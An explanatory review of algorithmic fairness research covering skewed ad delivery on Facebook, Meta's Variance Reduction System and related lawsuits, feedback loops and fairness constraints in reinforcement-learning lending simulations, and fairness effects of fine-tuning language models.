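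Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a field test in 190 countries of an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that was meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw the advert. Predicted interest is an unlikely explanation, since women clicked on it at a higher rate than men did. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the skew to price. Other advertisers pay more to reach younger women, so a system that looks for the most cost-effective views shows a gender-neutral advert to more men.

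In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation by running the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. When all US adults were eligible, the correlation between budget and men's share was −0.88. A small employer may therefore reach a lower proportion of women than a large employer running the same advert.

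### When the system predicts who will be interested

Ali and colleagues held the budget constant and varied the content. An advert for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male on average, and one for cosmetics reached an audience over 90% female. They then rebuilt the two adverts one component at a time. With a blank picture and no text, the bodybuilding advert's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics advert's was 40% male. Adding text or a headline changed little, but adding the picture brought back most of the skew.

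Each campaign's audience was skewed from the start, before many users could have reacted. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after about six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates hadn't changed significantly.

To check whether Facebook's software was analysing the pictures in adverts, researchers made some of them 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square. Among all US users, the invisible "masculine" pictures reached an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for the "feminine" ones. Since people couldn't see the difference, Facebook must have been classifying the pictures automatically and using the result to choose viewers, though the experiment doesn't show what data the classifier learned from.

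The job experiment ran five adverts for each of eleven occupations, each with a different picture: a white man, a white woman, a black man, a black woman, or a scene without people. All 55 adverts ran for 24 hours with the same eligible users and bidding strategy, and each linked to real vacancies. The lumber adverts reached an audience over 90% male and over 70% white, while the janitor adverts reached one over 65% female and over 75% black. In the most extreme cases, supermarket cashier adverts reached an 85% female audience and taxi driver adverts a 75% black audience.

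Facebook reported each audience's self-stated gender but not its race. Ali and colleagues inferred race using voter records from North Carolina, which list race and address. They uploaded a list of roughly 900,000 white voters from one set of media regions and a similar number of black voters from another set. Facebook reported views by region, so they could count a viewer in Raleigh as white and a viewer in Charlotte as black. They had to leave out the about 10% of views that came from outside these regions.

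The method can mistake regional differences for racial ones. If people around Raleigh are more interested in lumber work than people around Charlotte, for example, the difference looks racial. The researchers ran the housing adverts twice, swapping the races' regions the second time to cancel out such effects. They ran the job adverts with only one arrangement, so the racial figures for jobs are less reliable than the gender figures.

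The housing adverts varied in price and in whether the property was for rent or sale. White users made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% for cheap houses to buy, with little skew by gender. An advert that just linked to Google also reached a mostly black audience, comparable to that of the most skewed housing adverts. Ali and colleagues therefore count only differences between adverts as skew, because comparing any single advert with an even split would be misleading.

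A woman who isn't shown an advert for a lumber job may never learn that the vacancy exists, even if she would have applied. If the advert were in a newspaper that men read, she could pick up a copy and find it. The employer may not know that women aren't seeing the advert. Few people object when country music adverts reach mostly white users, but US law treats jobs, housing and credit differently from music, and the researchers describe the skew in such adverts as potentially discriminatory in the legal sense. Men may be more likely to want lumber work, in which case showing them the advert wastes less of everyone's time. The experiment can't rule this out, because it doesn't measure how many women would have applied. The researchers also caution that their results are for their own adverts, and that lumber companies' real ones might be more or less skewed.

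### The Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing adverts and settled on the same day. According to the Justice Department's web page on the case, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, stopped offering housing advertisers one of its audience-building tools, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta announced that it would extend the system to job and credit adverts, which the settlement didn't require.

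The VRS compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the adverts, from any advertiser, that eligible users saw in the past 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the views of this particular advert. The "variance", which isn't the statistical quantity of that name, is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

summed over groups. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50% and the advert's views are 40% male and 60% female, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. In other words, 10% of the views would have to move from women to men. This is a form of demographic parity, with the eligible audience as the baseline. Equal opportunity would require knowing which users would qualify for the flat, and nobody records that.

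Once a housing advert is running, the system repeats this measurement and applies a multiplier that raises or lowers the advertiser's bids. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, and adds random noise to protect privacy. The software that adjusts each bid receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or gender. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that, if the system works, the outcome is the same as if it had used those attributes directly.

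Multiplying the bid for women by 1.2 raises the job advert's total value to 0.023, which beats the game's 0.022 in the auction. Multiplying the bid for men by 0.8 also closes the gap, but by lowering the total value to 0.021, so that men don't see the advert either. The settlement doesn't rule out this second method, which researchers call levelling down.

The compliance targets apply to the share of housing adverts whose variance stays under a threshold. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the outside reviewer Guidehouse, reports the results for May to August 2024. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, and the Justice Department approved the choice.

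| Variance no higher than | Target, adverts with at least 300 views | Result | Target, adverts with over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, although 36% of the adverts in the first group still had a racial variance above 5%. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they started from totals that Meta had supplied, so the match does not verify the totals themselves. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data and found that the results depend on the confidence threshold for assigning someone a race. It considered Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable.

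Imana and colleagues found three gaps in the targets. The targets count views rather than people, so showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also give every advert equal weight. The target for race covers only 81% of adverts, so a platform could meet it while leaving out the largest 19%, which accounted for 78.9% of all views in a sample of 32,867 political adverts. There is no evidence that Meta has done this. Finally, the targets allow levelling down, where a platform narrows the difference between groups by making the better-served group worse off.

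### What the remedy did to real adverts

Imana and colleagues also tested the system from outside. They ran the same advert twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the VRS on, and once without the label. Running real housing adverts without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so they used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They used three audiences for race and three for gender, which made 36 pairs of adverts, with each advert costing $20.

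Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it. Gender variance was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs even without the VRS, so there was little to fix. The exact sizes warrant some caution because the researchers couldn't see the true eligible ratios. They estimated them by averaging the audiences of the VRS adverts, which almost guarantees that those adverts look close to the target. Still, adverts for products as different as golf and hair products ended up with similar audiences, and it is hard to see what besides the VRS would have caused that.

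With the VRS on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more to reach 1,000 people. For the hair product, which normally reaches mostly black women, four of six comparisons showed fewer viewers in both groups, including the group the VRS was supposed to help.

Imana and colleagues then tried a cruder remedy, dividing the $20 equally among black men, black women, white men and white women and running a separate campaign for each group. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did. The lost reach therefore seems to come from Meta's design rather than from balancing audiences itself. Housing advertisers couldn't use this method themselves, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them such targeting, but Meta could do it for them.

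The voluntary extension to jobs and credit appeared much weaker. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as housing, about 43–44% of its viewers were black. When they labelled it as a job or credit advert, 55–60% were black, close to the 60–65% with no label. The test used one advert with three audiences, but the results suggest that the legal targets mattered.

Those targets have now lapsed. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would run through June 27, 2026. Its list of reviewer reports ends with the fifth, from October 2024, and its page *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) dates from January 2025. It is unclear from the public record whether Meta still runs the system for housing adverts, and with what thresholds.

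### What auditors can't observe, and who has to prove what

Outside researchers can buy adverts and count who saw them, but neither they nor advertisers can see the bids, predicted click rates or quality scores for any user. The VRS multiplier and its effect on cost are also hidden, and even Guidehouse received no cost data. So nobody outside Meta can say how much of the skew in who sees an ordinary employer's advert came from prices and how much from predictions. Researchers also have to infer users' race. In paired tests, two copies of one advert would bid against each other for the same users, so Imana and colleagues gave them separate audiences, but competition from other advertisers may have differed between those audiences.

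Regulators have started to treat this secrecy as Meta's problem to solve. Global Witness, a campaign group, ran job adverts in the Netherlands and five other countries and found that mechanic vacancies went mainly to men and preschool teaching vacancies mainly to women. On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated indirectly by gender. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. According to a version of the story on the broadcaster KVIA's site, Meta had also failed to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. The complainants didn't have to explain how the skew arose, which would have been nearly impossible for them.

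France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion about job adverts on October 10, 2025. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* (2025) traces the case to Global Witness and two French women's groups. Meta rejected the ruling that November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

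The main US case concerns education, which the 2022 settlement didn't cover. Equal Rights Center's *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta disproportionately steers adverts for for-profit colleges to black users and adverts for public colleges to white users. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes it as the first case against Meta over education adverts, and one of the few that concern only delivery, not targeting.

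Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the centre hadn't identified specific consumers who could have sued and was stretching a general law on equal access to services to cover ad delivery. The judge disagreed in July 2025, and the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* calls the discrimination claim "archetypal". At that stage, a court has to assume that the allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish that any steering took place. Meta had also objected that the complaint gave no facts about how many black users in the District of Columbia, if any, received the for-profit adverts. Only Meta holds the delivery records needed to estimate that number.

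## Lending agents trained by reinforcement learning

A lending agent decides who gets a loan, and its decisions also change the pool of later applicants. Borrowers who repay become richer and may apply again, while applicants it rejects may not return.

Reinforcement learning suits this problem because it scores a policy on a whole sequence of decisions. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, set lending up as a version of the Markov decision process, the standard model of such sequences. At each step, a batch of people applies. The state is what the agent observes about them, including their wealth, their group and the size of the loan they want. The action is to approve or refuse each application, and the reward is the lender's profit:

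- 0.18 × loan, if the borrower repays
- −1 × loan, if the borrower defaults
- 0, if the agent refuses

A repaid loan also adds 17% of its value to the borrower's wealth, so each decision affects the next state. The agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + ζr₁ + ζ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the profit at step t and ζ, here 0.99, makes later profit count slightly less.

On a $30,000 loan, repayment earns the lender $5,400 and the borrower $5,100, while a default costs the lender the full $30,000. The lender breaks even when the chance of default, d, is 15.3%, the solution to 0.18 × (1 − d) = d. This reward does not include the borrower's group, but disparities between groups can still grow in two ways.

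### How a lender's decisions shape its own data

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it approves them. Computer scientists call such outcomes selective labels. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two groups would default, so lending to either group is profitable. The lender has records of 200 loans to group 1 but only 10 to group 2, and it stops lending to a group whose recorded default rate exceeds 15.3%. Two defaults among the 10 loans would exclude group 2, and the chance of two or more is 26%. The chance of excluding group 1 is about 1%.

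If the lender excludes group 2 by mistake, it makes no more loans to that group, so its estimate never changes. But if it is too optimistic about a group, it keeps lending, sees the defaults, and corrects its estimate. The errors that last are therefore mostly mistaken rejections, and they mainly affect groups with short records.

In the second feedback loop, rejections reduce the number of people who apply. Suppose that each group starts with 1,000 people who apply every year, the lender approves 80% of group 1 and 60% of group 2, and a quarter of those it rejects never apply again. Group 1 then loses 5% of its applicants a year and group 2 loses 10%. After ten years, group 1 has 599 applicants and receives 479 loans, while group 2 has 349 applicants and receives 209. Group 1 started with 1.3 times as many loans as group 2 and now gets 2.3 times as many. The gap in approval rates has stayed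 at 20 percentage points, so a lender that monitors only approval rates would see no change.

Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate a lending market of this kind in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*. People in the simulation drop out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. Each loop can worsen the other, because a group that applies less also produces fewer records.

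### Runaway feedback in an urn

The clearest formal result on such loops comes from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which models a police officer who visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. An urn holds one ball for each crime on record, coloured by neighbourhood. The officer draws a ball at random, goes to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

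If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits to neighbourhood A is a random draw from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls at the start. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in two parts of Oakland, the share would settle near 62% even if crime were equal, so the system never learns the true rates.

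Now let the chance of finding a crime on a visit be λ_A = 10% in A and λ_B = 11% in B. If x is the current share of A's balls, the chance that the next new ball is A's is

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

At x = 50% this is 47.6%, which would be the right share of visits for A. But when x reaches 47.6%, the chance that the next new ball is A's drops to 45.2%, and x keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the officer ends up going only to B.

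That result describes the limit, which the urn approaches very slowly when the rates are this close. The number of A's balls grows roughly as the number of B's balls to the power 10/11, so halving the ratio of A's balls to B's takes about 2,000 times as many records. The urn approaches its limit much faster when crime rates differ more. In a simulation with estimated Oakland drug-use rates, A should have received 56.7% of visits, but within 1,000 days the urn was sending the officer there every time. That version reduced the weight of old records by 1% a day to mimic PredPol, a commercial system. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

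The correction discards records in proportion to how often the officer visits each area. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, the system drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. A new A ball then appears with probability x × λ_A × (1 − x), and a new B ball with probability (1 − x) × λ_B × x. The factors involving x cancel, so the urn fills in the ratio λ_A to λ_B. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled near the right split. The proof assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail otherwise.

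A lender that divides its loans between two groups in proportion to each group's past repaid loans follows the same urn model. It could correct its records in the same way, or weight each record by 1 divided by the applicant's chance of approval. Neither method works for a group whose chance of approval has reached zero, because there are no records left to correct or reweight.

### When a fairness constraint harms the group it protects

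An obvious response to all this is to require equal approval rates, or equal rates among people who would repay. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what these rules do to borrowers one step later. In their model, a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. If π(x) is the share of a group with score x, τ(x) the chance of approval at that score and Δ(x) the average change in score after a loan, then the group's mean score changes by

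Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

As the lender approves more of a group, starting with its safest members, Δμ first rises, then falls, and may eventually become negative. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. They assume that any loan the lender expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. Under this assumption, a lender that maximizes only profit never lowers a group's mean score, but a lender under a fairness constraint can.

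Suppose a bank gains 1 unit from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, so it needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. A borrower's score rises by 50 points after repayment and falls by 100 after default, so a loan raises the score on average if the chance of repayment is above 67%. Group A has 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 30% chance. Group B has 900 people, of whom 630 have a 90% chance and 270 have a 30% chance. The bank maximizes its profit under each rule.

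| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Change in A's mean score | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20% | 70% | +7.0 | 325 |
| Demographic parity | 70% | 70% | −2.5 | 260 |
| Equal opportunity | 50% | 58% | +8.5 | 255 |
| Best outcome for A, within a profit budget of 15 | 50% | 70% | +8.5 | 310 |

Demographic parity harms group A because group B is much larger. The bank would rather make 20 bad loans in A than give up good customers in B. If B had only 400 people, the bank would stop at 50% in both groups, and A's mean score would rise by 8.5 points.

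Equal opportunity does better here, but Liu and colleagues prove that neither constraint is better in general. In some populations, equal opportunity harms the disadvantaged group and demographic parity helps it. In others, equal opportunity makes the bank lend less to that group than it would for profit alone. They also find that constraints help in more cases when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay. Selective labels tend to cause this underestimate, so the case for a constraint is stronger than the table suggests.

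The last row shows their alternative, which directly maximises the group's improvement while limiting lost profit. It costs the bank the least of the three interventions, but it requires knowing Δ(x), the effect of a loan on each kind of borrower.

Liu and colleagues stop after one round of lending. *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) simulated many rounds with Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a set of components for building such simulations. According to Palit and colleagues, one-step analysis failed to predict the long-run result even with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. An agent that satisfied equal opportunity at each step harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, but an agent that maximised profit did not.

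Whether imposing fairness helps depends on how people respond. VentureBeat's *researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes another 2020 paper, which compares a "leg-up" effect, where approval helps people qualify later, with a "lack of motivation" effect. Imposing fairness helped only when the leg-up effect was stronger.

### Measuring fairness over time

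Long-term measures differ in what they add up. Four matter here.

The wealth gap is the difference between the groups' mean wealth at a given time, |μ₁ − μ₂|. The inequality ratio divides one group's gain in mean wealth since the start by the other's, so it equals 1 when both gain equally.

Equal true positive rate over time applies the equal opportunity criterion to repeated lending decisions. The agent must approve the same share of creditworthy applicants from each group, either at each step or across all steps so far.

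Equal return compares the total benefit that each group receives. If b_t is the average benefit to a group's members at step t, such as loans received or wealth gained, the gap is

|E[Σ ζᵗ b_t | G = 1] − E[Σ ζᵗ b_t | G = 2]|

This measure adds up each group's results over time before comparing the groups, so unfairness to one group can cancel unfairness to the other. Suppose a lender's approval rate is 20 percentage points higher for group 1 in the first year and 20 points higher for group 2 in the second. With ζ = 1, the gap in return is zero, although the sizes of the two yearly gaps add up to 40 points. Someone in group 2 who needed a loan only in the first year doesn't benefit from the higher approval rate in the second.

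*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) used credit-score data to compute lending policies that brought two groups close together in the long run, but loan and repayment rates differed widely between them for the first 20 steps. A closed gap can also reopen. In the model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance alone pulls equally placed groups apart for a while, and a very small advantage from network effects can keep them apart permanently.

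### The Eutopia simulator

Palit and colleagues built a simulator, Eutopia, to test which of these quantities a lending agent should optimise. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth between $10,000 and $200,000 derived from a standard income dataset. Men start $13,200 richer on average. Within each group, the simulator ranks people by initial wealth and assigns each person a fixed default risk, from 25% for the poorest to 5% for the richest, so men and women are equally risky on average.

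Under the application rules, people in a richer group apply more often, and each approval briefly raises the application rate of the borrower's whole group. Together, these rules create a Matthew effect, in which the group that is ahead pulls further ahead. Approving every application treats men and women identically, but it makes men's wealth grow ten times as fast as women's. Under a fixed credit-scoring rule that uses gender, men's wealth grows 53 times as fast.

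The main comparison is between two learners. One uses ordinary policy gradient, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes profitable decisions more likely, and treats the population as fixed. The other uses performative policy gradient, which also calculates how its decisions will change future wealth and applications. Both train for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps and then keep learning through 3,000 more, with ten runs per setting.

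Each agent maximises profit plus a fairness term. This term is based on either the groups' true positive rates or their mean wealth, and it either penalises the gap between groups, rewards the lower of the groups' figures or rewards their sum. The weight on the term normally rises while the agent misses a target and falls once the agent meets it. These are the results for the performative learner, with wealth in thousands of dollars.

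| Fairness term | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's gain ÷ women's | Men and women never served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 | – |
| Gap in true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 | 24%, 21% |
| Lower true positive rate | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 | 26%, 15% |
| Sum of true positive rates | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 | 25%, 17% |
| Wealth gap, adjusting weight | 1.30 | 72 | 1.06 | 0%, 0% |
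| Wealth gap, fixed weight | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 | 1%, 1% |
| Poorer group's wealth | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 | 0%, 0% |
| Total wealth | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 | 6%, 0% |

Penalising the gap in true positive rates did almost nothing for women's wealth. The agent soon met its target, the penalty's weight fell to its minimum, and the agent then behaved almost like one that only sought profit. Men's and women's approval rates ended within 1 percentage point of each other, but men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, so men received four times as many loans per person. The share of women receiving a loan in each episode peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%.

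A penalty on the wealth gap keeps working because the Matthew effect keeps reopening the gap. With a fixed weight on this penalty, the agent approved 59% of men's applications and 58% of women's, and both groups kept applying at similar rates. The lender gave up 35% of the maximum profit, compared with 83% under the adjusting weight used in every other row. Palit and colleagues present the fixed-weight result as their main one, and they tried a fixed weight only for this penalty.

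Constraining wealth alone does not ensure that men and women end up equally wealthy. Rewarding the agent for the poorer group's wealth, or for total wealth, left women much wealthier than men, because neither reward term penalises a gap in women's favour.

The table also understates the wealth gap in a typical run. Palit and colleagues average each group's wealth over the ten runs before taking the difference, so runs in which men are wealthier offset runs in which women are. For the adjusting weight, the gap in the table is 72, but the average gap within a run was 252. The gap of 208 for the lower true positive rate has a standard deviation of 1,329, so individual runs probably had large gaps in both directions.

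Palit and colleagues conclude that long-term equity requires both a performative learner and a fairness term based on outcomes. I'm not convinced that the performative learner is necessary. The ordinary policy gradient learner did badly, approving nearly everyone in five of six settings and earning about 1.1 million. But they also tested soft actor-critic, a stronger ordinary method, and with a penalty on the wealth gap it reached a gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million, both better than their main result. They leave it out of the main comparison because it settles on nearly the same score cut-off whatever the fairness term. That is a reasonable argument against using it to study fairness terms, but its results still show that a lender in this simulator can do well without modelling the population's response.

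The second half is better supported. Soft actor-critic ended with a gap of 1,511 when the penalty was on true positive rates and 8 when it was on wealth, so the advantage of the outcome-based penalty doesn't depend on the learner.

Never lending to a quarter of men and a fifth of women is not in itself a sign of discrimination. A lender with perfect knowledge of risk would refuse the riskiest 49% of each group, because they default too often to be profitable. However, the wealth of the people left out never grows.

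### Learning about people the agent rejects

Eutopia's training reward is less affected by selective labels than a real lender's would be, because it uses each applicant's true default risk to calculate expected profit, even for applicants the agent rejects. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) addresses the harder problem, in which the agent doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

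An agent can't measure equal opportunity using only the people it accepts. Equal opportunity compares groups' approval rates among people who would repay. Everyone the agent accepted was approved, so the rate is 100% in every group and the measured gap is always zero.

One alternative is to predict the missing outcomes. But if the agent rejects 60% of a group and underestimates the share of them who would repay by 10 percentage points, it underestimates the whole group's repayment rate by 6 points. An agent that minimises the *measured* gap can exploit such errors without becoming any fairer. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap stays below a limit ω if the measured gap and the distortion from prediction errors each stay below ω/2. (Equal opportunity needs a somewhat stricter version.)

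The SELLF algorithm adds two penalties to PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The first applies when the measured gap is too large, and the second when the people the agent rejects look too different from those it has accepted, since predictions about unfamiliar people are unreliable. The second penalty makes the agent approve some doubtful applicants to learn about them.

The test used simulated borrowers with scores from 1 to 10. A borrower's score rises by one after repayment and falls by one after default. Every agent starts with 1,000 units of money.

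| Agent | Equal opportunity gap | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Three existing fairness methods | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Fairness method that sees every outcome | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, always rejecting the least promising | 0.05 | 1,326 |

The existing fairness methods left gaps close to PPO's, the smallest 0.30, because the gap they minimised always measured zero. SELLF nearly eliminated the true gap, but its profit was 246 units, 61% less than PPO's 625. The version that always rejected applicants with less than a 25% chance of approval earned 48% less than PPO.

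The results were weaker elsewhere. In a simulation of school admissions, SELLF reduced the gap in students' qualifications only from 0.15 to 0.12, and no method reached the target of 0.05. In a simulation of bail decisions, it reduced the gap in accuracy from 0.09 to 0.05 with almost no loss in performance.

This kind of learning also harms some borrowers, because some of the doubtful applicants will default, and in this simulation, as in Liu and colleagues' model, a default lowers their score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that addresses such harm. The user defines what counts as an unfair long-term effect, and the algorithm guarantees that its chance of returning an unfair model is below a tolerance the user sets. The method needs data on those later effects, which a lender may take years to collect.

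### Hiring and fraud detection

Training for reward alone doesn't always create a disparity. In *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to build a team of 100 employees from simulated applicants who matched Belgian population statistics. When the agent optimised only team quality, the gaps between men and women were close to zero on all five group measures, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. The agent was less consistent in treating similar individuals alike.

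This result is to be expected given the set-up, because the agent had little to gain from using gender as a shortcut. There were about as many men as women, the reward depended on qualifications and favoured neither gender, and applicants' visible features were a good guide to the right decision.

FAReL is a framework for cases where performance and fairness conflict more. It treats performance and each fairness measure as separate rewards, and trains one neural network to produce many policies with different trade-offs, which people can then choose from. It calculates fairness over a sliding window of recent decisions. In hiring, the agent achieved high group fairness with only a small loss of performance, but treating similar individuals more alike reduced performance more.

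Cimpean and colleagues also biased the reward by adding a bonus of 0.1 for hiring men or Belgian men. Group fairness barely changed, but the agents in this test were also optimising demographic parity and individual fairness. The result therefore shows that fairness rewards can offset a modest bias, but it doesn't show what the biased reward would have done alone.

Fraud detection was harder. The agent had to choose which card payments to check while treating customers from two continents fairly, even though their fraud rates differed. Policies with nearly the same reward differed greatly in their equal opportunity gaps, so a developer who looked only at performance could pick a much less fair policy for almost no extra reward. Longer windows improved group fairness because the agent had more time to make up for earlier decisions, but a policy that is fair over a long window may still be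 unfair over shorter parts of it.

The hiring result provides little evidence about feedback, because the agent draws applicants from the same population no matter how many it has rejected. Women who are repeatedly refused don't stop applying, though they might in Eutopia.

### From simulated borrowers to real ones

Each of these simulations makes assumptions about people, and the most important is what happens to a borrower who defaults. In Liu and colleagues' model, default damages the borrower's credit score, so lending too freely can harm a group. In Eutopia, a borrower who defaults is no worse off than one who never had a loan. This assumption makes approving everyone the best policy for borrowers, so Eutopia can't show the harm Liu and colleagues found. Palit and colleagues say their equal opportunity agents reproduce the delayed impact of fairness, but the mechanism is different. Women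 fall behind because they apply less, not because they receive loans they can't repay.

Eutopia is unrealistic in other ways. Under the fixed-weight policy, the average man receives 174 loans, and his default risk stays the same however rich he becomes. Results also depend on how strongly people respond to lending, which nobody measured. When Palit and colleagues halved the strength of this response, the average wealth gap within a run fell from 252 to 96, and when they doubled it, the gap rose to 1,201. They ran these tests with the adjusting weight, so we don't know how sensitive their main result is to the response strength. They describe Eutopia as a test-bed for comparing algorithms, not a universal solution.

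There are good reasons to use a simulator. Ordinary credit data come from a single approval policy, so they can't show how people would respond to another, and testing policies expected to harm people is hard to defend. But the same lack of data makes a simulator difficult to check. *FairSense* (2025), a "what-if" analysis tool for simulating long-term fairness in lending and other systems, takes its assumptions from existing studies and compares its results with earlier analyses of the same systems. Agreement between two simulations that share assumptions is weak evidence about real borrowers.

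The simulations are much better at disproving general claims than at estimating the sizes of effects. The claim that equal approval rates protect the disadvantaged group is false if it fails in one plausible population, and Liu and colleagues' model is enough to show such a failure. The claim that data on accepted applicants alone can show whether a lender satisfies equal opportunity is false in any population, real or simulated. But I wouldn't use Eutopia to tell a bank that closing a wealth gap costs 35% of its profit, or SELLF's results to say that it costs 61%.

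A bank could check one of the main assumptions without changing any decisions. Its records show how often people reapply after a refusal and whether that rate differs between groups.

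## Language models adapted to a task by fine-tuning, retrieval or memory

A bank that wants a general language model to assess loan applications can adapt it in three ways. It can fine-tune the model on past applications, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It can leave the weights unchanged and use a search tool to add relevant documents to each prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Or it can add a long-term memory, in which the system saves a record of each case and looks up similar ones later.

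Suppose the bank's old files show that its loan officers rejected women with short credit histories more often than similar men. Fine-tuning on these files can build that pattern into the weights, where it is hard to find and may affect any later decision. Retrieval introduces the pattern only when the search returns files that contain it, and the bank can delete those files. A memory may start empty, but each rejection can become a precedent for the next one, much as a lending agent's refusals shape its later data.

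### Changing the weights

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which is expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a matrix of weights W and learns a change to it from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the rank (the number of columns in B and rows in A) is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

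Earlier work found that some methods that limit what a model can learn, such as deleting some of its weights, reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LoRA does the same. It compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on two language models and two image models, using tasks that included detecting hate speech and guessing people's ages from photographs. LoRA didn't consistently treat groups less equally than full fine-tuning did, and its rank made little difference. With the weaker image model, LoRA was less accurate at guessing black people's ages and had a larger equalised odds gap when classifying gender, but both problems disappeared with a stronger model.

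These comparisons mainly show whether the method that uses less compute is worse than the one that uses more. Testing whether fine-tuning itself increases a disparity requires comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, which proved difficult. Ding and colleagues trained language models on gender-neutral Yelp reviews and had them predict each reviewer's gender. The models strongly favoured particular answer words or symbols for no clear reason, and reordering the options or using emojis as answers didn't help. A model that labels most reviewers as men may therefore only be favouring the symbol for that answer.

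*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) tested 235 fine-tuned variants of language models. Methods that add small trainable components, including LoRA, generally disturbed fairness less than methods that train an artificial prompt. No configuration was best on every fairness measure.

The content of the training data probably matters more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Tech Policy Press' *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias* describes an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-2, a model from 2019, on partisan text made it favour its own side more and disparage the other side more, especially when the text came from Republicans. When the researchers first removed all sentences that praised one's own side or attacked the other, the bias was similar to or lower than the original model's. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias Inheritance* (2025) examines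 a related risk, that a model's existing bias can enter the text it writes and grow when developers train on that text.

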